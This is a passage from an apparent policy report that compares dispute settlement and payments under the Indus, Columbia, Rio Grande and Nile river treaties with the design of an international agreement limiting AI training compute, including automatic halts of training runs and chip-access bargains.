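The three outsiders, called umpires, are a chairman, an engineer and an international lawyer. If the governments can't agree on them, they draw lots to decide which outside office-holders will choose them. If one government refuses to draw, the other can ask the president of the World Bank to name someone to do it. The Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Competence of the Court* (2023) recounts that the Bank's general counsel drew the lots in November 2016, and that the US Chief Justice, the head of Imperial College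 London and the Bank's president were each given one umpire to choose.

The court can sit with three umpires and two arbitrators, so a government cannot stop it by leaving its own two seats empty. But a boycott still weakens that government's position, even though all members declare that they are independent. An award needs four signatures. In a full court of seven, the three umpires need one more signature, which can come from an arbitrator on either side. In a court of five, it has to come from one of the two arbitrators chosen by the other government, so those two could block any award by acting together.

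The treaty sets no deadline for the first stage, so either commissioner can prolong it by insisting that there is more to discuss. India sent Pakistan the design of the Ratle plant in August 2012, and Pakistan objected that November. More than two years later, Pakistan's commissioner announced that a difference had arisen, and India's commissioner replied that it had not. Pakistan did, however, drop its objection to the freeboard at the Kishenganga plant after hearing India's technical arguments in the talks.

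### The International Joint Commission

The United States and Canada chose a different method in their Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909. Their International Joint Commission has six members, three from each country, who are supposed to act as one body and take no instructions from their governments. When the governments refer a problem to it, the commission sets up a study board, with equal numbers of American and Canadian specialists, to collect one set of data. The commissioners hold hearings on both sides of the border before they report. A majority requires four of the six, so it always includes someone from each country. The commissioners have seldom split along national lines.

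The commission can issue binding permits for dams that would raise the water level across the border, but it can only make recommendations on problems the governments refer to it. In 1928 the governments asked it about a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes were damaging farms in Washington State. Three years later it unanimously recommended compensation of $350,000. The US government was not satisfied, and a separate tribunal gave the final decision in 1941. The commission had more success with an irrigation scheme in North Dakota that threatened to carry polluted water and foreign fish into Manitoba. In 1977 it advised against building the parts that would affect Canada, and Congress scaled back the scheme in 1986.

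The treaty allows one government to refer a problem alone, but the two governments have always done so jointly, so in practice either can block an investigation by declining. Rivals would therefore find this method most useful for problems in which neither is accused of breaking the agreement. A joint board of American and Chinese engineers could study whether new training methods had made a limit on chip links obsolete, but it would be a poor way to find out whether either country had cheated.

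### Kishenganga, 2010 to 2013

The Kishenganga plant takes water from one tributary of the Jhelum, passes it through turbines and releases it into another. Pakistan was developing its own plant further down the first tributary. In May 2010 it asked for a Court of Arbitration to decide whether India could divert the water at all, and whether India could flush out silt by lowering the reservoir below its normal minimum level.

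A year earlier, Pakistan had also proposed a neutral expert for three other objections, and India had replied that this was "not warranted at present". Once the arbitration was under way, India argued that an expert should have looked at the case first. The judges unanimously rejected this argument because only an actual request for an expert keeps a matter from going to the court, and nobody had made one.

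In February 2013 the court allowed the diversion but required India to leave some water in the river. In December it set the amount at 9 cubic metres per second, or the whole flow whenever the river carries less. It also ruled that India may not empty such reservoirs to flush silt, except in an unforeseen emergency. The ban did not apply to plants already in operation, or to those under construction whose designs Pakistan had seen without objecting.

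In 2011, the judges had also temporarily barred any permanent works on the riverbed that might make it impossible to restore the river's flow. They told the two governments to inspect the site together.

India appointed its two arbitrators and argued its case to the end, and the plant opened in 2018. The case is good evidence that rivals can use a court while they are still talking to each other, but weaker evidence that they obey its rulings, because the award gave India the diversion it most wanted.

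### Two requests about the same dams

The Kishenganga award left several design questions open, and the Ratle plant raised similar ones. Pakistan objected, among other things, to Ratle's spillway gates being about 31 metres below the reservoir's lowest normal level. In July 2015 Pakistan's commissioner gave notice that he would ask for a neutral expert on both plants, and India's commissioner replied that they should keep talking.

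A year later, India and Pakistan had both changed their positions. India's commissioner gave notice on 11 August 2016 that he wanted an expert, and Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration on 19 August. India's formal request for an expert reached the World Bank on 4 October.

The Bank called the situation "unprecedented" and expressed "profound concern" about parallel proceedings, but considered itself bound to act on both requests. In December 2016 its president paused both appointments, hoping the two countries would agree by the end of January. They did not, and the pause lasted until 31 March 2022, over Pakistan's objections. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) describes the Bank's role under the treaty as "essentially ministerial", meaning that the Bank carries out set tasks with little discretion. The treaty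 made it hard for India or Pakistan to block an appointment, but did not provide for a delay by the Bank itself.

In October 2022 the Bank appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as neutral expert, and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as chairman of the court. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings (India v. Pakistan)*, India signed Lino's terms of retainer. But India appointed nobody to the court and has never appeared before it.

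Murphy asked Lino whether they could coordinate their work. India objected, and in May 2023 Lino declined. They have still arrived at a workable division of labor. The court interprets the treaty's general rules, and Lino applies them to the two plants. In January 2025 Lino decided he was competent to rule on the designs. He considered the court's questions "at a higher level" than his own, according to the Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025).

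The two proceedings could still produce conflicting results. If Lino accepted an outlet at Ratle that the court's interpretation of the treaty prohibits, India and Pakistan could each cite a binding decision in its own favour.

### India's case against the court

India says the World Bank breached the treaty by setting up the court. The treaty's text gives this argument some support. It provides that a neutral expert "shall" deal with a difference if either commissioner considers it technical and asks for an expert, and that the steps leading to a court do not apply while an expert is dealing with the matter. India's commissioner considered these differences technical, as Pakistan's commissioner had in 2015. Business Standard's *Indus Waters dispute tests State sovereignty against international law* (2026) quotes Rishabh Gandhi, a former judge, as saying that Lino's finding on his own competence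 gives India's argument "some weight".

The timing counts against India. When Pakistan asked for a court, India had announced that it would seek an expert but had not yet asked the Bank for one, and under the Kishenganga ruling an announcement is not enough.

The court also rules on its own jurisdiction, because under the treaty it "shall decide all questions relating to its competence". India set out its objections in a letter to the World Bank in December 2022 but did not argue them in The Hague. The judges treated the letter as a formal plea, divided it into six objections and unanimously rejected all six in July 2023. They also held that India's absence made no difference, because the treaty clearly provides for the possibility that one side may refuse to take part.

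India is reasonably uneasy about a court that rules on its own powers, since courts are usually reluctant to find that they have none. But if each government decides for itself whether a court is valid, as India has done, the losing side can escape any judgment. India's complaint about two overlapping proceedings is stronger than its complaint that the court is illegal, because the treaty lets either side start a procedure and doesn't name anyone to decide which should go first.

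India put the treaty in abeyance in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. That June the court ruled that India's decision could not end a case already in progress, because events after a case begins do not affect a court's power to hear it. It added that the same reasoning would apply to Lino's proceedings, which India itself had requested. India has since stayed away from those as well.

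### The award of 31 August 2026

Pakistan then asked the court to rule on the treaty's status. The judges held a three-day hearing in April 2026, and India did not respond to its invitation, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) reports. They pieced together India's case from its letters and its officials' public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out their answers:

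| India's ground for abeyance | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| India is sovereign | Sovereign states must still keep their treaties |
| Pakistan refused to renegotiate | The treaty imposes no duty to renegotiate, and letters show that Pakistan was willing to talk |
| Pakistan obstructed Indian plants with objections and lawsuits | The treaty gives Pakistan the right to bring them |
| Pakistan supports terrorism, which hinders India's use of the rivers | Even if true, this would not be a material breach of a treaty about water, and India has gone on building plants |
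| Population, energy needs, dam technology, security and the climate have changed | The changes were foreseeable, not central to the original bargain, or too small to transform India's obligations |

The judges also considered whether war could justify suspending the treaty. They found that India and Pakistan were not in an armed conflict at the time, and that a treaty of this kind would continue during one. They concluded unanimously that the treaty "remains fully in force" (quoted in Nukta, *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty*, 2026).

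India's best defense might have been to call the abeyance a countermeasure. International law sometimes lets a state withhold what it owes to make another state stop breaking the law, and India had said that the abeyance would last until Pakistan stopped supporting terrorism. The judges rejected this defense as well. They found that the suspension would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent it from resuming performance and disable the procedures for settling disputes. Their reasoning is thorough, but India had no lawyer there to challenge it.

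India did not change its policy after the award. Its foreign ministry replied that the "so-called Court of Arbitration" could not rule on sovereign decisions and that the abeyance remained in force, according to Arab News.

### The halt at Ratle

On the same day, the judges granted Pakistan three interim measures, which are temporary orders that protect a case until it is decided. The first two bar India from pouring concrete above specified levels for the dam wall and for the structure that holds the turbine intakes. Both bans last until 90 days after Lino's final decision. He expects to give it in July 2027, so the bans should end around October 2027. The third measure requires India to tell the court, Lino and Pakistan about any change to its construction schedule, because India had stopped sharing updates.

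The judges asked whether Pakistan's claims were plausible and whether waiting would do harm. Pakistan did not have to prove that the design breaks the treaty. Under its own schedule, India would finish most of the concrete before Lino ruled, and removing reinforced concrete afterwards would be extremely difficult and expensive. The judges refused two further requests as unnecessary, one to confirm that India was building at its own risk and one to tell India to return to full compliance until the court ruled on the treaty's status.

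The order still lets India build below the specified levels, where the disputed features are not yet fixed. This sensibly limits the harm if the restriction proves unnecessary, since Lino may still approve the design.

India said that the court's pronouncements "will have no effect" on its projects, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). A flood had already interrupted work at the Ratle plant. Builders had diverted the Chenab around the site in January 2024, when they planned to open the plant in May 2026, according to Power Line's *Chenab river successfully diverted at Ratle HEP in J&K* (2024). SANDRP's *July 2026 Chenab flood damages Ratle HEP coffer dam in J&K* (2026) reported that on 23 July 2026 the flood poured over and damaged the cofferdam, the temporary wall that keeps the river out of the site, and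 suspended construction. If satellites show little new concrete this winter, the flood will explain it at least as well as the court's order.

### Eleven years and ninety days

River procedures are slow even when they work. The table shows how many training runs of 90 days, the length used in earlier examples, would fit into each procedure.

| Procedure | Time from request to decision | 90-day training runs |
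|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert on Baglihar, 2005–2007 | 25 months | 8 |
| Kishenganga arbitration, 2010–2013 | 43 months | 14 |
| Designs of Kishenganga and Ratle, 2016–2027 (expected) | 131 months | 44 |
| Interim measures at Ratle, March–August 2026 | 180 days | 2 |

The World Bank's pause accounts for 64 of the 131 months, and the rest would still have taken five and a half years. Even the urgent procedure took 180 days. In that time, the cluster of 100,000 chips from the earlier example would perform

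100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 × 180 ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

or about six times a limit of 10^26.

India and Pakistan can tolerate some delay because, if Lino rules against an outlet at Ratle, India could in principle rebuild it and Pakistan could see whether it had. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a set of files that its owner can copy in minutes. An order to delete the model would come too late, because nobody could confirm that the owner had destroyed every copy. A compute agreement should therefore not borrow the timetable of the Indus procedure.

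### Technical and legal questions

A compute agreement would produce both technical and legal disputes. Whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP is a technical question that an engineer with access to the logs might settle in days. If the agreement is unclear about whether reinforcement learning on a finished model counts as part of the original run, that is a legal question, and it should go to a panel that includes lawyers because the answer affects every later case.

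Sending technical and legal disputes to different bodies creates an extra argument about which is which. In 2015 Pakistan wanted the expert to judge the two plants, but in 2016 it asked for the court, just after India had agreed to the expert. A compute agreement could have a duty officer who assigns every complaint within, say, two days, with no appeal. Some complaints would go to the wrong body, but that would do limited harm if the engineer could pass a legal point to the panel and continue with the rest. The agreement should also make the panel's interpretation binding on the engineers, so that two valid decisions can't contradict each other.

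The first stage also needs a deadline. Two national officials should have a chance to clear up a misunderstanding before anyone else becomes involved, but a week is long enough for this because a training run may last only three months.

### Appointments and absences

A compute agreement could copy part of the Indus treaty's method of appointing umpires. That method uses lots, outside office-holders and a quorum that one side can't break, and it produced a court without India's help. But a compute agreement would have to remove the discretion that allowed the World Bank to wait. The parties could agree on a standing list of engineers and lawyers when they sign, and the next available person on it would take each case automatically. The Indus treaty allows for a standing panel of umpires, but India and Pakistan had none in 2016.

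A standing list of experts costs money even in years without disputes. Many of the people who understand large training runs work for the companies that carry them out, or own shares in those companies. Members' knowledge would also go out of date quickly, so the parties would have to renew the list every year or two. Each renewal would give the parties a chance to obstruct it, so existing members should stay until they are replaced.

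Proceedings should also continue when one party stays away, as they have on the Indus. Otherwise a state could avoid any finding by not turning up. The decision would be less reliable, because the judges would hear only one side and lack any records the absent state holds, as happened with the logbooks. To reduce this problem, members of the standing list could fill the absent state's seats, so that its opponent's appointees don't gain a veto, and the panel could pay an independent lawyer to argue the absent state's case.

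Neither change would make the absent state obey a ruling, so a training run could continue despite one. A ruling would still be useful, because other states would learn from it whether a refusal had any legal basis and could take that into account when deciding how to respond.

### An automatic halt

To stop a training run in time, a halt would have to begin without a hearing. A well-supported complaint, or an anomaly that the operator could not explain, would stop the run for seven days, and the halt would then lapse unless the engineer on the case renewed it. A pause does less damage to a training run than to a building site, since the developer can save a snapshot of the model, use the chips to serve customers and resume training later.

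False alarms would be the main expense. In the earlier example, 1,000 data centres produced about one false alarm a day. If every alarm caused a seven-day halt, about seven sites would be idle at any time. Suppose that the average site has 20,000 chips and that an idle chip costs its owner $2 an hour. One halt would then cost

20,000 × $2 × 24 × 7 ≈ $6.7 million,

and a year of them about $2.5 billion. If there were one real breach a year, only one halt in 366 would be justified, and operators would soon stop taking them seriously. A quick technical check that cleared 95% of the false alarms first would leave about 18 unnecessary halts, at a cost of about $120 million. Roughly one halt in 19 would then be justified, if the check never cleared a real breach by mistake. Real checks would sometimes do so.

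The Ratle order suggests a way to reduce the number further, because until the expert rules, it bars only work that would be hard to undo. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the cluster of 100,000 chips has reached 5 × 10^25 FLOP when a complaint arrives. The cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so it would need more than 14 days to pass the limit. If the engineer can decide in ten days, the run can continue in the meantime. If the cluster had already reached 9 × 10^25 FLOP, it would pass the limit within three days and would have to stop at once. This works only if inspectors trust the count. If the complaint is that the operator has falsified it, the run should stop immediately.

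A state might also complain in order to delay a rival. Making it pay for groundless halts would not deter it much, since $6.7 million is a small price for holding up a competitor's best model for a week. Limiting each state to a few automatic halts a year would work better, but a state that had used up its halts would have to wait for a ruling even if its next suspicion was correct.

Finally, someone has to confirm that the halt is real. Power readings could not confirm it if the chips were still serving customers. Inspectors would have to either shut down the whole site, which would interrupt service to those customers, or rely on network taps that engineers have not yet finished. Until the taps are ready, a rival could check only a full shutdown, which governments would accept only for short periods.

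## Unequal positions upstream and downstream

The state that is ahead in AI loses the most from an automatic halt, so it has the least reason to agree to one. States that share a river face a similar problem, because an upstream state can harm a downstream one just by using the water, and the downstream state can seldom do the same in return.

The exceptions mostly involve fish and flooded land. Washington State's Grand Coulee Dam ended the salmon runs into the Canadian part of the Columbia in the 1930s, as Canadian Geographic's *‘We want to let the salmon know we’re still here’* recounts. Seattle's dams did similar damage on the Skagit, and the city's electricity company must now plan a way for fish to get past them, according to *Seattle's dams blocked Canadian salmon. That could finally change* (Moskowitz, 2026). But a dam that blocks salmon doesn't give the downstream state a flow of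 water it can cut off when it wants something from its neighbour.

### What it costs to leave water in the river

Suppose the upstream state would gain g a year by diverting water into new canals, and the downstream state would lose h. If h is larger than g, any yearly payment between the two leaves both better off than the diversion would. With g at $40 million and h at $100 million, a payment of $70 million works like this:

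| Outcome ($ million a year) | Upstream state | Downstream state |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion, no payment | +40 | −100 |
| No diversion, no payment | 0 | 0 |
| No diversion, payment of 70 | +70 | −70 |

Without the payment, the upstream state diverts the water because it gains 40 by doing so. If the downstream loss were only 25, no payment could stop the diversion, since the downstream state would offer at most 25 and the upstream state would need at least 40.

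The upstream state could also take the money and divert the water anyway. Suppose the downstream state would notice and never pay again, and the upstream state values each year at 90% of the one before. Keeping the bargain earns it 30 a year more than diverting, and the future it would throw away by cheating is worth

30 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 270.

Cheating pays only if it brings in more than $270 million at once. A season's irrigation water is worth less than that, but a secret training run that put a state well ahead of its rival might be worth more.

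In the model, the upstream state may divert the water unless somebody pays it not to. Downstream states usually reject that assumption. *Rivers* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026), a chapter on the international law of shared rivers, describes how upstream states claimed that sovereignty let them do as they liked with water on their own territory, while downstream states claimed that it entitled them to the river's natural flow. In the 1890s the US Attorney General, Judson Harmon, took the upstream view when Mexico complained that American farmers were draining the Rio Grande.

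If the downstream state has the right to the water, the upstream state must buy permission to divert it. It would have to offer at least 100, the downstream state's loss, for a gain of only 40, so it doesn't divert the water and nobody pays. The water ends up in the same place whichever state holds the right, and only the payment differs. Two governments can therefore agree on what should happen to a river and still fail to make a deal, because paying would concede that the other side holds the right. The United States and Mexico avoided this problem in 1906, when the United States promised 60,000 acre-feet of water a year (about 74 million cubic metres) and Mexico waived its legal claims over the American diversions.

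According to Criddle and Fox-Decent, international law now requires upstream and downstream states to consult and negotiate in good faith. That duty is useful, but it doesn't determine the terms they agree on.

### Canada's half of the power

The best-documented payment between countries that share a river goes from the United States to Canada. In 1948 a flood on the Columbia destroyed Vanport, then Oregon's second-largest city, and killed more than 50 people (Wiley 2026, *The Columbia River Treaty*). About 40% of the river's flow starts in Canada, so American dams alone could not control it.

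In 1951 the United States proposed a dam at Libby, Montana, whose reservoir would reach 42 miles into Canada. Canada objected and proposed to divert up to 15.5 million acre-feet of the Columbia for its own use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Columbia River Treaty Review* (2022). In the model's terms, Canada was showing that its g was high. The International Joint Commission, which had been studying the basin since 1944, eventually recommended storing water in Canada.

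The *Treaty relating to cooperative development of the water resources* (1961) compensates Canada for a service as well as for restraint. Canada runs its three treaty dams partly for American benefit, and in return receives half of the extra electricity that American plants could generate with the stored water. Engineers calculate the extra electricity in advance by comparing output with and without the Canadian storage. If the figures were 11,000 and 10,000 megawatts, Canada would receive 500 megawatts at the border, less transmission losses.

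The calculation assumes that the American plants make the best use of the improved flow. When their operators let water past the turbines to help young salmon, Canada's share doesn't fall. This protects Canada from American decisions, but it also means the two countries are dividing a theoretical gain. Many American users think the formula now overstates the real gain. Canada has replied that without its share it would see no reason to continue the treaty.

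The drafters also included penalties that no court had to enforce. The United States paid $64.4 million for sixty years of flood control, but each part of the payment fell due only when the storage began operating. Each month of delay reduced the amount, by $192,100 for the dam at Arrow Lakes. If the United States chose to build at Libby and then failed to start on schedule, Canada would gain the right to divert much more of the Kootenay, a tributary that crosses the border.

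Long contracts were risky for both sides because nobody in 1964 could have known what the power would be worth in 2000. Canada sold the first thirty years of its share of the electricity to American utilities for $254 million, which helped to pay for the dams. In 2012 the American agencies that run the treaty valued that share at $229 million to $335 million a year. Prices had risen about sevenfold since the 1960s, so the sale was a better deal than these figures suggest. Estimates of the value of AI compute would go out of date much faster.

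The two countries agreed in July 2024 on the outline of a new bargain:

| Term | Earlier arrangement | 2024 outline |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved flood storage | 8.95 million acre-feet | 3.6 million acre-feet |
| Payment for flood storage | $64.4 million, once | $37.6 million a year, rising with inflation |
| Payment for navigation, irrigation and other benefits | None | $16.6 million a year, rising with inflation |
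| Canada's share of the power | Set by formula | 305 average megawatts, falling to 225 by 2033–34 |

Canada's share of the power is smaller than before. But *Agreement in Principle*, a page from the Province of British Columbia, which owns the power, explains that the old formula could have reduced the share to nothing by the end of the 2020s.

The United States paused the negotiations in March 2025, while President Trump was threatening Canada. In OPB's *US pauses Columbia River water-sharing negotiations with Canada amid Trump threats* (2025), John Wagner, a specialist at the University of British Columbia, pointed out that Trump could not simply pause the interim arrangements too, because the two governments had already approved them by an exchange of notes. These arrangements secure the power share until 2044 and the flood storage for three years. Wiley, who works for a trade association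 of American ports and shippers, wrote in January 2026 that negotiators were still settling details, but the Province of B.C., whose officials take part in the talks, describes them as paused. Without a new treaty or an extension, reserved flood storage ends in 2027. The United States would then have to make effective use of its own reservoirs before asking Canada for help, and pay for any losses that the help caused.

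The notes were drafted well enough that the payments continued after the talks stopped. But this is still an easy case, because the two countries are allies with a century of joint engineering.

### Replacement canals for Pakistan

On the Indus, by contrast, India, the upstream state, helped pay for the canals and dams that Pakistan needed to replace water from the eastern rivers. This reduced the harm to Pakistan (h) rather than compensating India for giving up its gain from the water (g).

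Replacement works can cost more than the upstream state is willing to pay. Suppose they cost 60 a year and remove the downstream loss completely, while the upstream state gains 40 from the diversion. It will contribute at most 40, so someone else has to pay the other 20. On the Indus, most of the rest came from the United States and its allies. India's contribution was worth about $174 million at the exchange rate of the time. *Tarbela Dam*, an essay critical of the project, puts the whole fund at $895 million, which makes India's share about 19%.

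The United Nations' *Indus Basin Development Fund Agreement* (1962) lists the other contributions. The United States promised $177 million in grants, up to $70 million in loans and the equivalent of $235 million in Pakistani rupees, together more than half of the fund. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and West Germany gave grants, and the World Bank lent up to $80 million. The contributors said they wanted to support the region's economic development and its peace and stability. The contributions proved too small, so the donors added more in 1964.

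The World Bank held the money and released it only for agreed works. Pakistan had to hand over plans, cost estimates and construction schedules, keep records of what it bought, and let the Bank's staff inspect the sites. If Pakistan defaulted, the Bank could suspend payments, and a majority of the parties would decide whether to resume them. Pakistan accepted outside inspection because the Bank was paying for dams it badly wanted.

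War tested the arrangement within five years, when India and Pakistan fought in September 1965. On 10 November, a minister asked India's lower house to consider the sixth annual instalment (Lok Sabha, 1965). In the upper house that month, the government was asked whether Pakistan had misused the money to build a canal near Lahore for military purposes, and whether India would suspend its payments (Rajya Sabha, 1965). India went on to pay all ten instalments. It helped that India paid the World Bank rather than directly paying the country it had just fought.

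The benefits were uneven within Pakistan. The same critical essay argues that the federal authority set up to build the works let the central government consolidate power at the expense of smaller provinces. A payment between states can satisfy both governments and still leave some of their citizens worse off.

### Two rivers, two upstream states

Under their 1944 treaty, the United States supplies Mexico with 1.5 million acre-feet of Colorado water a year, and Mexico owes an average of 350,000 acre-feet a year from tributaries of the Rio Grande. Neither pays the other for its water, because each has reason to worry that the other might hold water back.

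Mexico receives more than four times as much water as it owes the United States. Mexico fell behind on its deliveries, and in March 2025 the United States refused, for the first time, a Mexican request for extra Colorado water for Tijuana. Fortozo (2025) notes in *Mexico reaffirms water treaty commitments* that this delivery was outside the treaty. The United States kept supplying the water it owed, so it could put pressure on Mexico without breaking the treaty.

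It is hard to tell how much this achieved. In December 2025 Trump threatened a 5% tariff on Mexico unless it released water at once, and within days Mexico agreed to release 202,000 acre-feet. The threat's force came from America's much larger economy, not its position on either river. Criddle and Fox-Decent call the Rio Grande a success story for cooperation, which is fair over a century, but the recent deals also owe something to American economic power.

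An exchange of positions can also cause conflict within a country. The Mexican cities that use Colorado River water are far from the farmers in northern Mexico who must give up water. In 2020 thousands of those farmers seized a dam and closed its valves. The Mexican government sent its National Guard to reopen them, and a protester died in the clashes.

### The Nile

Ethiopia and Egypt have no arrangement for payment or exchange. Ethiopia is upstream on the Blue Nile, which supplies more than half of the water that reaches Egypt. For most of the twentieth century, though, Egypt had the stronger position. A 1929 agreement with Britain gave Egypt a veto over works in British territories upstream, and a 1959 agreement with Sudan divided the expected annual flow, with 55.5 billion cubic metres for Egypt and 18.5 billion for Sudan. Ethiopia was not a party to either agreement.

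In 2006 Mark Zeitoun and Jeroen Warner proposed a theory of such cases, which they called hydro-hegemony. They argued that control of a shared river depends on a state's position on it, its overall power, and its ability to build the infrastructure to use the water. A strong downstream state can use its army, its influence with lenders, favourable treaties and its own account of what is fair to stop a weaker upstream state from building. Egypt fit this description well for decades.

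Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in 2011. It raised most of the money at home, partly by selling bonds to its own citizens, so Egypt's influence with foreign lenders no longer mattered much. The reservoir can hold about 74 billion cubic metres, more than Egypt's yearly share under the 1959 agreement. Filling it evenly over five years would have held back about 15 billion a year. Ethiopia did most of the filling in the rainy seasons of 2020 to 2024. Egypt avoided a severe shortage because the rains were good and it had a large store of water behind its own dam at Aswan.

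The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam generates electricity, so most of the water flows on to Sudan and Egypt. The danger is greatest in a long drought, when Ethiopia might want to keep water that Egypt needs. A deal on releases in dry years should help Egypt much more than it would hurt Ethiopia. Yet when Ethiopia opened the dam in September 2025, the three countries had no binding agreement on how to run it. A few weeks later, Egypt blamed releases from the dam for flooding downstream, which Ethiopia denied. In January 2026, Trump offered to restart American mediation.

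The legal claims help to explain the failure. If Egypt paid Ethiopia for water in a drought, it would seem to admit that Ethiopia could otherwise keep it. For Ethiopia, accepting Egypt's historical share would mean endorsing a division that others made without it. *Transboundary water allocation in practice* (McCracken, Turgul and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues the ways treaties divide water, uses the Nile as an example of an allocation that may have made a dispute worse. Egypt and Sudan have also refused to sign a newer agreement for the whole basin.

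Critics say the theory of hydro-hegemony focuses too much on governments and water. Jan Selby, a political scientist, objected that power over a river comes largely from economic relations, within and between countries, that have little to do with rivers. The theory can also fit almost any outcome after the event. Egypt counts as the hegemon if it blocks a dam, and as a hegemon under challenge if Ethiopia builds one. The theory is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. Anyone applying it to Ethiopia in 2010 would at least have asked whether the country could finance a dam alone.

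### Who is upstream in compute

No single state is upstream in compute. Several control something that others need, and each has a different kind of hold:

| Holder | What it can withhold | How others might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading chip designs, design software, parts of chipmaking tools | Own designs, smuggling |
| Netherlands | Machines that print the finest circuits | Years of development at home |
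| Taiwan and South Korea | Fabrication of advanced chips, and their memory | Factories elsewhere |
| China | Gallium, rare earths and other refined minerals | New refineries, stockpiles |
| American AI companies | Access to the strongest models | Own research, theft, copying from answers |

The machines in the second row come from one Dutch company, ASML, and use extreme ultraviolet light. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell them to China, largely because the United States pressed it not to. Hydro-hegemony helps explain this, since the Dutch have the better position in the supply chain, but the Americans have more power and have used it to direct how an ally uses its position. A compute agreement that relied on control of the chip supply would therefore need Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean cooperation, and those governments might want something in return.

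China's control over minerals gives it real but less targeted leverage. It refines nearly all of the world's primary gallium and most of its rare earths, which have many uses besides AI chips. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on rare earths, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States. The truce resembled an exchange of positions, China's in minerals for the United States' in technology.

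China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes large data centres easier to supply. This gives China an advantage in the AI race but not an upstream position, because it cannot switch off an American data centre.

### Copying from the leader

The state with the strongest models seems to be in the upstream position because its systems could harm others first. Unlike an upstream state, though, it is also exposed because a follower can learn from its work, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

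On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, and nobody outside the companies can easily measure the effect.

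A compute limit would barely touch it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token. If a follower trained a model of 405 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of a leader's answers, it would use

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about one four-thousandth of 10^26. The follower still has to build a decent model first, which costs far more. But a limit on the size of training runs would restrain the state that discovers new abilities more than the state that copies them, and the leader's negotiators would certainly notice.

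On the Columbia, Canada's water storage improves the flow for everyone downstream. Under the treaty, American plants need approval from the American body that runs it to generate power from the better flow, and Canada gets half of the gain. A leader in AI could similarly license distillation in return for payment or inspection. But Canada could have refused to build the dams, while an AI company that sells answers to millions of customers can't easily tell which of them are training a competitor.

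### A lead can shrink

A downstream state will still be downstream whenever the treaty is renegotiated, but a lead in chips may last only a few years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of a type of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells, though the prototype had not yet made working chips. Withholding supplies can also shorten a lead. Ethiopia learned to do without foreign lenders, and export controls have given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

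The harm from AI may also reach the state that causes it. A stolen model could attack computers in the country where it was trained, and a system that its developers can't control endangers them too. Suppose each of two states gains 40 by racing, loses 15 to the risks of its own systems and inflicts a loss of 60 on the other. If both race, each ends up with 40 − 15 − 60 = −35, whereas each gets 0 if both hold back. A state that races alone gets 25, so each is tempted to race, and the state that held back gets −60.

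Neither state has to pay the other in this case, because each can offer its own restraint. The arrangement is more like the exchange on the Colorado and the Rio Grande than the payments on the Columbia. But if the leader's gain from racing is 80, it gets +5 when both race, so it prefers the race to mutual restraint. The follower still gets −35. A payment of between 5 and 35 from the follower to the leader would make mutual restraint better for both than racing.

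If the leader expects its advantage to halve within two years, that payment will soon be unnecessary, so the follower has a reason to wait and the leader has a reason to settle early, while the follower would still pay for its agreement. The risk continues while they bargain. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is will also use very different figures in this calculation. One that sets its own risk at 1 instead of 15 will ask for a much higher price.

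### What could be traded

Money is the easiest thing to hand over and probably the least persuasive. At the earlier price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year would cost

100,000 × $2 × 8,760 ≈ $1.75 billion.

Governments could afford to compensate a company for that, but it would be harder to compensate a state that thought its military security was at stake. AI also has no good counterpart to the calculation of power with and without storage on the Columbia, because nobody can say what a cancelled model would have been able to do.

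The Indus fund is a better guide. If a state had to replace its insecure chips before others would trust what they record, it might refuse to pay. At an assumed $30,000 each, replacing 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, and replacing the 5 million in the earlier ledger would cost $150 billion. Countries that own few chips but would share the danger could contribute, as Australia and Canada did for Pakistan. A bank or agency could hold the money, release it as the new chips were installed at declared sites, and inspect them. This kind of fund would suit AI chips well, at least for a first group of large sites.

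The bigger offer would be access to advanced chips in return for inspection. A state that cannot buy enough good chips would get them by letting its rival see how it uses them. The United States already treats access as something it can sell. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The government might have asked for inspections instead.

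Critics could object that supplying chips arms a rival. Indian politicians had the same worry about the canal near Lahore. As in that case, the supplier can partly address the worry by restricting the goods to agreed sites and checking that they stay there. But a state that receives 100,000 chips for its hospitals can move 100,000 of its own to its army, just as foreign money for dams let Pakistan spend more of its own budget on other things. Inspections would therefore have to cover all of the buyer's large sites, not just the imported chips. That is a much bigger concession, and the buyer might reasonably ask the supplier to accept the same inspections.

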